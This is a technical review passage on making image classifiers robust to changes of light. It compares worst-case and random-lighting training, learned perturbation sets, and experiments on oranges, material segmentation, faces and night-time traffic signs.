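Suppose that a natural change of light makes a model misread a photograph. If the perturbation set contains that change, an attacker could have chosen it too, so the photograph also counts as an error in the worst-case test. Averaging over all photographs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim P}\big[\text{err}(\ell)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\ell\in S}\,\text{err}(\ell)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\ell\in S}\,\text{wrong}(x,\ell)\Big]$$

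S is the perturbation set, and P is the distribution of natural light, all of which lies inside S. The term err(ℓ) is the share of photographs the model misclassifies under light ℓ, and wrong(x, ℓ) is 1 if it misclassifies photograph x under that light and 0 otherwise. The left side is the natural error. The right side is the error when an attacker picks the worst light for each photograph separately, which equals one minus the robust accuracy.

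The middle term is the error under the single worst light for the whole collection. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) study this term in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*. It describes an attacker who must commit to one change before seeing any test image. This single worst light is closer to a natural shift, because dusk falls on every sign in a street alike. The error under it can be much lower than the error under the worst light for each sign. In the earlier example of 20 signs under 50 lights, if a model fails on one light per sign and that light is different for each sign, the error is 5% under the worst single light but 100% under the worst light for each sign.

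*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) includes the same bound and warns that an attack cannot measure the worst case under natural shifts if its perturbation set does not match those shifts.

The bound also depends on finding the true maximum, which a search can miss even when it works as designed. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) points out that attacks usually maximize the loss instead of the number of errors. Suppose a network for 43 types of sign gives the correct label a confidence of 2.4% under one light and every other label slightly less. The answer is right, but the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label) is about 3.7. Under another light, the network gives the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.7. A search for the highest loss picks the first light and misses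 the error.

Finally, every change in the set has to preserve the label, as Robey assumes. A set breaks this assumption if it includes light too dim for anyone to read the digit.

### When the set misses natural light

If natural light varies in a way that the set leaves out, the bound says nothing about it, and training harder may not help. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, proves this for a linear model. The training there adds a penalty on how much the model's internal representation moves when the input changes in chosen directions. For a direction with penalty μ, and an overall penalty weight λ, the model's sensitivity becomes

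$$\text{sensitivity}(\lambda)=\frac{\text{sensitivity}(0)}{1+2\lambda\mu}$$

Suppose natural light varies in brightness and colour, and the developer penalizes only brightness, with μ = 1. At λ = 10, sensitivity to brightness falls to 1/21 of its original value. Sensitivity to colour does not change, even at λ = 1,000, because its μ is zero. If the developer instead splits the same penalty evenly, with μ = 0.5 for each, both sensitivities fall to 1/11 of their original values at λ = 10. The even split protects less against changes in brightness but leaves neither direction unprotected, and Rajput recommends it when the developer does not know which directions matter.

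The theorem does not cover deep networks, where training on one change can carry over to similar ones. Low sensitivity also does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives every image the same label has no sensitivity at all. But in general, good scores on the few natural changes tested do not prove that the training covered the rest.

### A better bound with a worse average

Worst-case training can give disappointing results even when the set contains all natural light, because lowering the worst-case error may raise the average error. The table gives an invented example in which model A has had ordinary training and model B has had worst-case lighting training.

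| Condition (invented) | Error, model A | Error, model B | Frequency, town 1 | Frequency, town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast day | 5% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Full sun | 5% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Light shade | 5% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dusk | 10% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Night, under headlights | 60% | 25% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| **Average error, town 1** | **6.0%** | **15.55%** | | |
| **Average error, town 2** | **33.5%** | **21.0%** | | |

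Model B has the lower worst-case error, 25% against 60%, and its average error stays below 25% in both towns, as the bound requires. In town 1, however, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as model A. Model B's error is 10 points higher than model A's in each of the first four conditions and 35 points lower at night, so it has the lower average error only where night driving makes up more than about 22% of the total.

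The bound guarantees an improvement only when the trained model's worst-case error is below the ordinary model's natural error. That holds in town 2, where 25% is less than 33.5%, but not in town 1. It also fails for the US sign network that Zhong and colleagues retrained on random shadows, whose worst-case error of 59% is far above the original network's 0.37% on untouched signs. Even if triangles covered every natural shadow, the retrained network could be much worse than the original on ordinary roads and still satisfy the bound. It may well be better, but showing that would require tests on real photographs.

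In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) consider worst-case training too conservative and average-case training too fragile. They propose minimizing the error that a model stays at or below in a chosen share α of conditions. With α = 95%, that error in town 1 is 10% for model A and 20% for model B, so the method selects A. In town 2 it is 60% for A and 25% for B, so the method selects B. Setting α to 100% is the same as worst-case training. The method needs training data from many separate conditions because it treats them as a sample of the conditions the model will be used in later.

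Worst-case error is also a poor guide when the set includes a condition in which no model can do well. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three models and three conditions. The first model has error rates of 1%, 1% and 49%, the second has 1%, 49% and 49%, and the third has 49% in all three. All have the same worst-case error, so worst-case training does not favor the first. If the bad condition is near-darkness, including it can hide large differences in how well the models perform in daylight.

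One remedy is to look for a model with low error in as many conditions as possible. Another is to subtract the lowest error that any available model achieves in each condition, and minimize the worst remainder. In the example, the first model has a remainder of zero in every condition, while the worst remainder for each of the other two is 48 points. No model does well in near-darkness, so the subtraction keeps that condition from deciding the result.

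### When random lighting is enough

Theory also gives some guidance on whether the search is worth doing. Montasser and colleagues show that if some available model makes no errors under any change in the set, a developer can add all the changed copies to the training data and train in the ordinary way. With enough data, a model that fits all the copies will also have a low error under the worst change. This result favours random-lighting training for mild shade on a legible sign, as long as the random draws cover the set of changes well.

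If no model is perfect in every light, ordinary training on the relit copies minimizes the average error and may leave a high error in a difficult condition. An alternative for a finite list of conditions starts with equal weights, trains a model, raises the weights of the conditions in which it did badly, and repeats. The final predictor picks one of the resulting models at random for each image. With enough data, its error in the worst condition comes close to the lowest that any single model of that kind can reach. The amount of data needed grows with the flexibility of the models combined with the lighting changes, and halving the permitted gap between the two errors roughly quadruples it.

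Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that when data are finite, adding correctly labelled examples can raise a model's ordinary error, even if a perfect model exists. A simple example of their argument has two measurements whose true weights are 1 and 0. Fitting selects the smallest weights that match the training data, which do not yet constrain either weight, so both are set to 0. Adding an example in which both measurements equal 1 forces the weights to sum to 1, and each becomes 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away. If the second measurement has ten times the variance of the first in ordinary images, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

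Extra lighting examples could lower accuracy on ordinary images if they make features vary together that vary separately in real scenes. More varied data would then help, and in the linear model studied by Raghunathan and colleagues, the problem disappears once the data constrain every weight. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy less as the training set grew. They also recommend using unlabelled photographs to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model, which eliminates the loss in their linear setting.

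The training data may also contain a misleading cue. For example, if most of the stop signs are in shade, a model may learn to treat darkness as evidence of a stop sign. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses such cues in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. When the misleading feature agreed with the label only moderately often, training on perturbed data reduced the model's reliance on it, provided that the perturbation limit applied to each coordinate separately. When the misleading feature almost always agreed with the label, this training helped only if the reliable feature was easier to distinguish. In other cases, it could increase reliance on the misleading feature. These results come from theory and synthetic data, and the perturbations are not changes of light. Training on lighting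 attacks might better reduce reliance on the stop-sign cue because these attacks change the darkness directly.

### Two measures of a learned set

A developer who doubts that a formula contains natural light can learn the set from photographs instead. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator g on pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after a real change. The generator takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z, and outputs a changed photograph. Limiting the size of z gives the set

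$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

They then propose two measures of how well the set represents a real changed photograph x̃. The *necessary subset* property requires a close match somewhere in the set:

$$\text{there is an } x'\in S(x)\text{ with } d(x',\tilde{x})\le\delta$$

where d is a distance between pictures, such as the average squared difference between pixels. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires random draws to give the real change a high probability:

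$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\epsilon}\big[\,p_{g(z,x)}(\tilde{x})\,\big]\ge\delta$$

Here p_ε is the distribution from which the program draws z, and p_{g(z,x)} is a distribution over pictures, centred on the generator's output. The threshold δ is a minimum likelihood rather than a maximum distance.

Worst-case training depends on the necessary subset property, because a search can find a harmful light even if random draws would rarely produce it, whereas random-lighting training depends on sufficient likelihood. If dusk makes up one draw in 100,000, the set contains dusk, but random draws will hardly ever include it in training.

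Wong and Kolter report that the average distance from a real photograph is 0.006 for the closest match in their set of lighting changes and 0.049 for a random draw. If these are squared differences on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 8% of the range in the closest match and 22% in a random draw. Because the set contains natural light only approximately, the bound is approximate too, and a model could be right on the closest match but wrong on the real photograph.

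A set can also satisfy the necessary subset property and still be too large. The set of all possible pictures would satisfy it, but no model could label every picture in that set correctly. A developer therefore has to check separately that the set contains little besides pictures in plausible light.

### What three perturbation sets contain

The table compares smooth relighting with spherical harmonics, a single triangular shadow, and a set learned from photographs.

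| Natural effect | Smooth relighting | Triangular shadow | Learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object brighter or dimmer | Yes | Dimmer only, if the triangle covers it | If the photographs vary this way |
| Light of another colour | Yes | No | If the photographs vary this way |
| Soft light from a new side | Yes | No | If the photographs vary this way |
| Hard-edged cast shadow | No | One, with straight edges | If the generator can reproduce it |
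| Highlights and bounced light | No | No | If the generator can reproduce them |
| Grain in a night photograph | No | No | Only with night photographs |
| Headlights on a reflective sign | No | No | Only with photographs of such signs |

The smooth lighting used by Liu and colleagues filters out unrealistic patterns, which they consider an advantage, but it also filters out some natural ones, such as the sharp pattern of light through a blind. Their three-parameter daylight model is narrower still and leaves out street lamps and indoor light. Smooth relighting should therefore transfer best to rounded matte objects under a soft sky or large windows, and less well to flat signs.

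The set of triangular shadows covers a narrow part of natural light, but it includes the sharp edges that smooth relighting lacks. Before casting a shadow on a real sign, Zhong and colleagues cast a test shadow at the site to measure k. A developer can't do this for every road in advance, so the training set needs a wide range of k. Even then, it would leave out dappled tree shade and the bluish tint that skylight can give shadows.

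A learned set can include effects that nobody has a formula for, but only if they appear in the photographs used to train it. Wong and Kolter used about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lights, so there is no reason to expect their set to include a sign lit by headlights. Paired photographs of the same scene in different conditions are also hard to collect outdoors. Robey avoids this problem by learning from two unmatched collections, such as sunny and snowy street scenes, and the same approach can produce models of darkness. However, the generator then only has to make the first collection as a whole resemble the second, so in principle it could turn a 30 sign by day into an 80 sign by night and still match the overall mix of signs. Without pairs, a developer also cannot measure how far each real change is from its closest match in the learned set.

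Training on several sets side by side would fill only some of the gaps, because natural effects occur together. A sign at dusk under an orange street lamp, with the shadow of a pole across it, belongs to neither the smooth set nor the triangular one. To approximate it, the program would have to relight the sign and then add the shadow, searching over 34 numbers (27 lighting coefficients, six coordinates for the triangle's corners and one k) instead of 27 or seven. The larger set would contain more natural photographs, but it would also give the attacker more ways to succeed, so the bound would cover more kinds of light but be looser for each.

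## Tests on real photographs under changed indoor light

Smooth relighting should transfer best to rounded, matte objects, and an orange is nearly both. Liu and colleagues used oranges to test whether training on light found by search helps with real photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of tiny photographs with about 500 training pictures each, and added 100 rendered oranges to the orange category.

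### Oranges under a projector

The rendered oranges came from 3D models, seen from ten directions against plain backgrounds ranging from black to white. In the worst-case version, the search started from the light of a real place and changed it for up to 30 steps, stopping once the current network misclassified the orange. Small changes were enough early in training, but later the search needed dramatic ones and sometimes failed. In the random-light version, the program shifted each lighting coefficient by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. Both versions replaced their 100 pictures every epoch.

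Liu and colleagues then took 500 photographs of real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit. The table shows the average accuracy of five networks for each kind of training.

| Training data | Accuracy on the 500 photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% |

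All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the extra oranges did no visible harm there.

The random-light networks were trained on as many rendered oranges as the adversarial ones, with the same 3D models, camera positions and backgrounds, so the 25-point gap between them must come from the choice of light. The adversarial search may not explain the whole gap, because it was also allowed to change the light by larger amounts. In principle, its 30 steps of 0.05 could move a single coefficient by 1.5, three times the limit for random light. If the projector's patterns were also extreme, random light with a wider range might have narrowed the gap.

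The 36-point difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. Random light is one possible cause, but these networks were also trained on more oranges, on plain backgrounds, from a camera angle that may have resembled the laboratory's. A control with 100 rendered oranges under one ordinary light would have separated the effect of random light from the others, but Liu and colleagues did not include one.

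The paper also does not explain the low baseline. Random guessing among 100 categories is right 1% of the time, so at 4.6% the ordinary network hardly recognised the oranges at all. Something other than the light, such as the background or the way the camera rendered colour, may have caused the errors. If so, the extra oranges may have fixed a problem that a developer with a better baseline would not face.

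Every test photograph shows an orange, so a network that labeled everything "orange" would score 100%. The adversarial networks don't do that, since their accuracy on ordinary photographs is unchanged at 77%, but they might still label an apple or a lemon "orange" under the projector. Testing them on photographs of other fruit under the same patterns would have shown whether they do.

Still, it is encouraging that the training seems to have helped with light partly outside its perturbation set. A projector is a nearby source on one side, while the renderer assumes distant light and leaves out cast shadows and shine.

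### A thousand scenes under 25 lights

Wong and Kolter ran a broader test, with many kinds of object and a perturbation set learned from photographs. Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019) had taken these photographs for the Multi-Illumination dataset, described in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*. They placed a camera in front of more than a thousand small indoor scenes of everyday objects and took 25 pictures of each. For each picture, motors turned a flash towards a different part of the walls or ceiling, and the light that bounced back lit the scene. A chrome ball and a grey ball in every picture record the light that reached the scene.

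These photographs show real shadows, highlights and light reflected between objects. The range of light is narrower than one would expect from the number of pictures. *VPR-Bench* (2020), which reuses some of the scenes, describes the 25 directions as fixed in advance, and *VIDIT* (2020) points out that the light source never changes. No picture shows a scene lit by a warm bedside lamp or a window at dusk.

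### How the generator learns a change of light

Wong and Kolter's generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder made of three networks trained together. At each training step, the program picks two photographs of the same scene under different lights, a starting photograph x and a target x̃.

An encoder looks at both photographs and describes the change between them with 256 numbers. For each number it gives a mean and a spread instead of a single value. A second network, called the prior, looks only at the starting photograph and gives a mean and a spread for the same 256 numbers, which amounts to a guess at the changes of light that are likely in that scene. The program draws a list z from the encoder's range, and the generator tries to turn x and z into the target. Leaving out constant factors, training minimises

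$$\|\tilde{x}-g(z,x)\|^2+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\tilde{x})\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the generated picture and the real target. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q differs from the prior's distribution p, and β sets its weight. Without the second term, the encoder could copy the target into z. The generator would then reproduce the training pictures well, but a random z would give a meaningless picture.

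Once training is over, the encoder is no longer needed, since an attacker has no target photograph. The prior supplies a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the photograph at hand, and the attacker chooses a list u:

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\qquad \|u\|\le\epsilon$$

Suppose one of the 256 numbers controls light from the left, and the prior for a certain kitchen gives it a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5. Setting u = 2 changes the number to 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2, and the generator brightens the left sides of the cups. Worst-case training uses gradients to search over u, while random-lighting training draws u from a bell curve cut off at ε.

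Wong and Kolter encoded real changes of light in scenes held out from training and set ε to the length of the largest, 17. Half of the real changes had a length of at most 7.35, and three quarters were at most 8.81, so the full set is about twice as wide as most real changes require. They preferred a set that was too large to one that missed real changes. In their pictures at the full radius, the attack begins to cast dark shadows that hide the objects.

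### Labelling materials in real and generated light

The task was material segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as fabric, plastic, paper or another material. Wong and Kolter compared four ways of training, using pictures of 125 by 187 pixels. They tested the models on 30 new scenes, first on the real photographs under changed light and then against attacks that searched the learned set. The table gives the share of pixels that each model labelled correctly.

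| Training | Real changed light | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Real relit photographs | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case training on the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Worst-case training improved accuracy in real light by 4.5 points over the model that had seen only one light. Random draws improved it by 4.3 points without a search, and the 0.2-point difference is far too small to mean anything with 30 scenes. Training on the real relit photographs did better than both. Its 3.5-point lead over worst-case training is more substantial, though Wong and Kolter give no margin of error for it.

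Worst-case training led by 8.3 points against the attack at full strength. If some photographs were attacked in this way and the rest showed natural light, about 30% would have to be attacked before worst-case training gave the higher overall accuracy. At radius 7.35, the size of a typical real change, its lead was only 1.4 points, and about 71% would have to be attacked. Most of its advantage therefore appears under changes of light larger than nearly all of those in the dataset.

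Each test favours the model trained on similar images. The attacks search the same generated pictures that the worst-case model trained on. The natural-light test uses different rooms but the same 25 flash directions as the real relit training photographs, so the model trained on those photographs faces hardly any shift in lighting. A test under desk lamps and windows would be fairer, and might narrow or reverse the gap of 3.5 points.

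The generator's errors probably also contributed. It was trained on the same dataset that supplied the real training photographs, so it had no extra information about light. Its pictures, especially the random draws, match real ones only roughly.

A generator can still do better than direct training in other settings. Wong and Kolter also learned a set of twelve artificial corruptions, including fog, blur and changes of brightness, for small photographs from CIFAR-10. Training directly on the corrupted pictures gave 87.7% accuracy on corrupted test pictures, while training on random draws from the learned set gave 90.5% and worst-case training gave 90.3%. Formulas produced these corruptions, so the result is weak evidence about real light. As in the material test, searching for the worst case did not improve average accuracy over random draws.

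### The price of a guarantee

A search can miss the most harmful light, so Wong and Kolter also tried a method that gives a guarantee, called randomized smoothing. The program relights a photograph many times with random lists u, lets the model label each version, and takes a vote for every pixel. If the winning label's share of the vote is p, no u within the following radius can change the result:

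$$\text{radius}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the spread of the random lists, which was 6.90, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. To cover every change up to 7.35, a label needs about 86% of the vote. (The program estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.)

The model labelled 12.4% of pixels correctly with a guarantee at that radius. On the real relit photographs, its accuracy was 30.7%, below the 37.2% of the model trained under a single light. The size of the random lists may explain this. A list of 256 numbers with a spread of 6.90 has a typical Euclidean length of about 110, more than six times the radius of the whole set, so most of the pictures used in the vote fall far outside the light that the generator learned to produce. The guarantee also covers only generated pictures,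 not photographs taken under a real lamp.

### Why the search helped with oranges but not with materials

In both experiments, a model trained on varied artificial light did better than one trained without it. The results seem to conflict on whether such training is the best choice, but only Wong and Kolter had real relit photographs to compare it with. Liu and colleagues did not train any network on oranges photographed under the projector, and training on a hundred such photographs might well have beaten the 65.8% from rendered ones.

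The two studies differ on the benefit of the search itself, which added 25 points for the oranges and almost nothing for the materials. One likely reason is that a search helps more when random draws are a poor match for the light in use. For the materials, Wong and Kolter drew random light from a generator fitted to the same kind of light as the test, so the draws already covered much of what the model needed. For the oranges, Liu and colleagues drew random values for 147 coefficients, 120 of which barely affect a matte surface, with no guide to the light the projector would produce.

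The starting points also differed. A network that recognises only one orange in twenty has much to gain from difficult examples of that single object. The material model has to handle hundreds of objects at once, and its 37% accuracy under changed light probably reflects both the effect of the light and how hard it is to tell materials apart in a small picture.

A developer who can photograph a room with a lamp in different positions should therefore start by doing so. Worst-case training is more useful when such pictures are unavailable, or when someone may choose the light to fool the model.

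### Photographs of a screen with the lamps on and off

Newer evidence supports the case for real photographs, although it does not include worst-case training. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier in several ways and tested it on the new photographs.

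With only cropping, resizing and flipping, the classifier reached 49.6% accuracy on the new photographs. Adding strong digital distortions lowered this slightly, to 49.1%, even though the same distortions raised accuracy on a standard set of artificially corrupted images from 51.0% to 57.4%. When real captures made up half of the fine-tuning images, accuracy on the new photographs rose to 55.8%. A defence that improves accuracy on edited pictures can thus fail to help on photographs, at least for changes that come from the room and the camera.

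Camera settings affected accuracy more than the lamps did. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps off changed the accuracy of four models by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with automatic exposure and the lamps on, but 79.0% with the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues picked those settings by their accuracy on the test images, so accuracy would be lower if the camera had to set its own exposure. Even so, adjusting the exposure of a fixed indoor camera could improve accuracy with less effort than retraining the model.

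A screen makes its own light, so the ceiling lamps in this test added light over the picture without shading the objects in it. A successor dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Prints reflect lamplight as any flat object does, but they still lack the shading of a real cup or chair.

### Relit faces as training data

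Training on randomly relit photographs can make face recognition less accurate. Crispell, Biris and colleagues (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation for Pose and Lighting Invariant Face Recognition*, estimated the 3D shape of the face in about 2.4 million training photographs and rendered each one under five random lights. They tested the resulting networks on real photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. The network trained on the original photographs put the right person first in 89.3% of searches. Adding a relit copy of each photograph lowered this to 87.5%, while adding a copy with the head turned raised it to 91.5%.

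Crispell and colleagues suggest that their simulated light was harsher than the light in the test photographs. In one harshly lit example, training with relit photographs corrected a mistake, which fits that explanation. But replacing only 5% of the training photographs with relit ones lowered the result to 86.7%, almost as far as replacing half of them (86.4%). If harsh light were the whole explanation, replacing so few photographs should have lowered the result less.

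Errors in the relighting may be part of the answer. The method assumes that the original light was the same from every side. If light from a window had left one cheek in shadow, the program treated that cheek as dark skin and added new shading to it. In *Illumination-Invariant Face Recognition with Deep Relit Face Images*, Le and Kakadiaris (2019) separated the albedo of the face from its shading before relighting it at random, and they report that recognition became more robust to changes of light.

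The classic test with controlled light is Extended Yale B, which contains 2,414 photographs of 38 people under increasingly severe lighting. It is now too easy to be decisive. *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression* (2025) reports 99.3% accuracy on the most extreme photographs, where several older methods reached 29% to 37%. Its method achieves this without searching for harmful light, by comparing patterns of change between neighbouring pixels, much as Wang and colleagues' edge maps did for shaded signs.

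A newer face dataset, *POLAR* (2025), would allow a better experiment. It contains photographs of people taken by 32 cameras while 156 lamps around them lit up one at a time. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of these pictures shows the face under any mixture of the lamps, with its real shadows and shine, as long as the pixel values are still proportional to the light. A developer could search over the 156 weights for the worst mixture and compare training on worst-case lighting with training on random lighting, without a renderer's errors affecting either.

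### Rendered rooms and generated relighting

Recent work on artificial lighting for training has mostly aimed for variety, without searching for adversarial lighting. In *Controllable Data Augmentation Through Deep Relighting* (2021), training on relit images made the matching of small image details more robust on several benchmarks. Newer generators can relight whole videos. *RoHIL* (2026) uses one to turn each recording of a robot at work into five versions under different light, keeping the recorded movements and rewards unchanged. *UniRelight* (2025) can produce dusk and night versions of a scene, but it cannot switch on a lamp visible in the picture, one of the most common lighting changes indoors.

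Tests of such training often use simulated light as well. Watanabe and colleagues, for instance, tested their robot-control models against spotlights in a simulator. *On the Illumination Influence for Object Learning on Robot Companions*, a 2020 paper on robots that learn to recognise objects, reports a large gain under simulated changes of light and a slight loss on unmodified pictures. It also states that the gain does not translate directly to natural light.

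In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) trained a network on rendered pictures and tested it on real photographs. They moved a virtual camera through a simulated house and rendered the view at about 100,000 points under ten lighting conditions, using ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene. The network learned without object labels, by giving similar descriptions to pictures taken from nearly the same place. In one version, part of the network also had to group the pictures by their lighting, so that it kept information about the light.

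Zhu and colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its descriptions of real photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 20.2% for the ordinary version and 21.7% for the one that also learned about lighting. On objects in dark photographs, the two versions scored about the same, at 28.7% and 28.9%. When simple edits of brightness, contrast and colour replaced the ray-traced light, the gain on ImageNet photographs shrank to less than half a percentage point, within the variation between runs.

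## Tests outdoors by day and at night

A daytime photograph that software has darkened still shows a scene lit by one distant source, so dimming the whole picture by one factor cannot reproduce the uneven light at night. That light comes from many small lamps at different distances, often in different colours. Light from a small lamp spreads out as it travels, so a sign 10 metres away receives about 16 times as much of it as a sign 40 metres away.

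At night the camera also needs a longer exposure, which can blur a nearby sign. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 centimetres during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, but 67 centimetres during one of a thirtieth. The picture is noisier, and light from bright lamps scatters inside the lens and covers part of the scene with glare. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of sign recognition on small in-car computers, treats roads lit only by headlights as the extreme case. There the picture has a very wide range of brightness, and some signs reflect much more light than others. With an exposure that suits the road, a reflective sign may come out pure white.

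*YOLO-LLTS* (2025), which presents a sign detector for low light, warns that tests on daytime pictures converted to look like night cannot accurately measure how a model performs at night. Its developers instead built a dataset of about 4,000 photos taken at night. Their warning applies to one of the main experiments on worst-case training for dark traffic signs.

### Learning a change of brightness from other signs

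Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, wanted a classifier trained on well-lit signs to recognise dark ones without using dark pictures from the same dataset. They modelled the change in brightness by training a generator on bright pictures and unmatched dark ones from GTSRB, the German sign dataset.

The generator encodes a photograph as two lists of numbers, one for its content (the sign itself) and one for its style (here, mostly the brightness). To change the light, it keeps the content, replaces the style and decodes the result. A second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make pictures that this network classifies as real. The style list has only eight numbers for signs, so it can serve as the lighting parameters.

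Robey and colleagues then trained classifiers in three ways, each of which also used the original photographs:

- **Random draws:** render each photograph under one or more random styles, and train on all of them.
- **Highest-loss draws:** try ten random sets of styles, and train on the set that gives the highest loss.
- **Gradient search:** start from a neutral style and take ten steps that raise the loss.

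Choosing the highest-loss draws is a fairly weak search because the published algorithm compares the total loss over a batch of 64 photographs, in which hard and easy draws largely cancel out. If the losses vary independently, keeping the worst of ten batches raises the average loss by only about 0.2 standard deviations, while picking the worst of ten draws for each photograph would raise it by about 1.5. Of the three methods, only the gradient search comes close to full worst-case training.

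The test signs came from CURE-TSR, a dataset recorded in Belgium. The table gives the results from Robey's thesis, which reports more variants than the 2020 paper.

| Training | Dark signs | Over-exposed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| Worst-case changes to single pixels | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| One random draw | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| Five random draws | 72.4% | 66.4% |
| Highest-loss set of ten | 71.4% | 66.6% |
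| Gradient search | 67.8% | 72.8% |

On dark signs, a single random draw per photograph improved accuracy by 25 points, and the gradient search improved it by 20. On over-exposed signs, the gradient search improved accuracy by nearly 7 points, while random draws gained almost nothing. Worst-case training in which the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range did slightly worse than ordinary training on both kinds of sign.

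### Night made with software

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) explain in *CURE-TSR* that they added the darkness to their videos with Adobe After Effects, a visual effects program, although Robey describes the dark test signs as photographed at night. They also state that GTSRB was recorded in the daytime, so the dark German signs that the generator learned from do not show night either, despite their label in the thesis. An appendix to the 2020 paper correctly lists the variation in CURE-TSR as artificial.

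The experiment therefore shows that a brightness change learned from German daytime photographs helps with digitally darkened Belgian ones. This is useful evidence of transfer between datasets, but the experiment did not include headlights, street lamps or real night-time noise.

Normalising each picture may be a simpler remedy, even for this artificial darkness. This includes subtracting an average from the values and dividing by their spread. Temel and colleagues did this before testing a small network much like Robey's, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Even severe darkening lowered its accuracy by a few per cent at most.

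Suppose a picture has two pixels with values of 100 and 200. The mean is 150 and the spread is 50, so normalising the picture on its own gives −1 and +1. If software darkens both pixels to a fifth of their values, they become 20 and 40, with a mean of 30 and a spread of 10, and normalising them still gives −1 and +1. Much of the 25-point gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that this standard data-preparation step would have prevented.

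Normalising pictures does not correct for real darkness. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 classifier on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on real night photographs. Accuracy was 80.4% by day and 48.3% at night. Normalising each picture lowered the night score to about 42%. No single rescaling can correct a picture in which a street lamp lights half of a parked car and leaves the other half black.

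Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colour of the training pictures, a crude form of random-lighting training, did help with these photographs. Without these changes, the same network scored 36.0% at night, about 12 points lower.

### Searching for the most disruptive darkening

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity Min-Max*, added a search to this kind of training and tested it on real night photographs. They used no night photographs in training. Their search looks for the darkening that most changes the model's features, the list of numbers by which the network represents a picture internally. Training then teaches the network to give the original and the darkened picture similar features. Leaving out some extra terms, the objective is

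$$\max_{F}\;\min_{D}\;\text{sim}\big(F(I),\,F(D(I))\big)$$

where I is a daytime picture, D the darkening, F the part of the model that computes features, and sim the similarity between two sets of features.

Without further limits, the search would find a useless answer, because a completely black picture has very different features from the original. Luo and colleagues prevent this by restricting D to a curve that darkens each pixel without changing which of two pixels is brighter. The program applies

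$$h(x)=\alpha x^2+(1-\alpha)x$$

eight times, where x is the pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1. A network chooses α separately for each pixel and colour. With α = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 falls to 0.45 after the first round and to 0.16 after the eighth. A pure white pixel would stay at 1 however often the program applied the curve, so a second adjustment lets white areas darken too.

The method has two stages:

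1. Start from a model trained by day and keep its weights fixed. Train the darkening network to lower the similarity between the features of each picture and its darkened copy. Extra terms in the loss keep the picture close to a randomly chosen brightness, prevent colour casts and make the darkening vary smoothly within objects.
2. Fix the darkening network and train the model. Ask for brightness levels between 0 and 0.2, with some random variation across the picture. Reward the model for similar features and for correct labels on both versions.

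This differs from the worst-case loop that alternates attacks and updates. The darkening network learns to disturb the original daytime model, then stays fixed as that model improves. It also targets the features instead of the classification error, so a darkening that changes the features a lot may leave the label correct even when a smaller change would cause a mistake.

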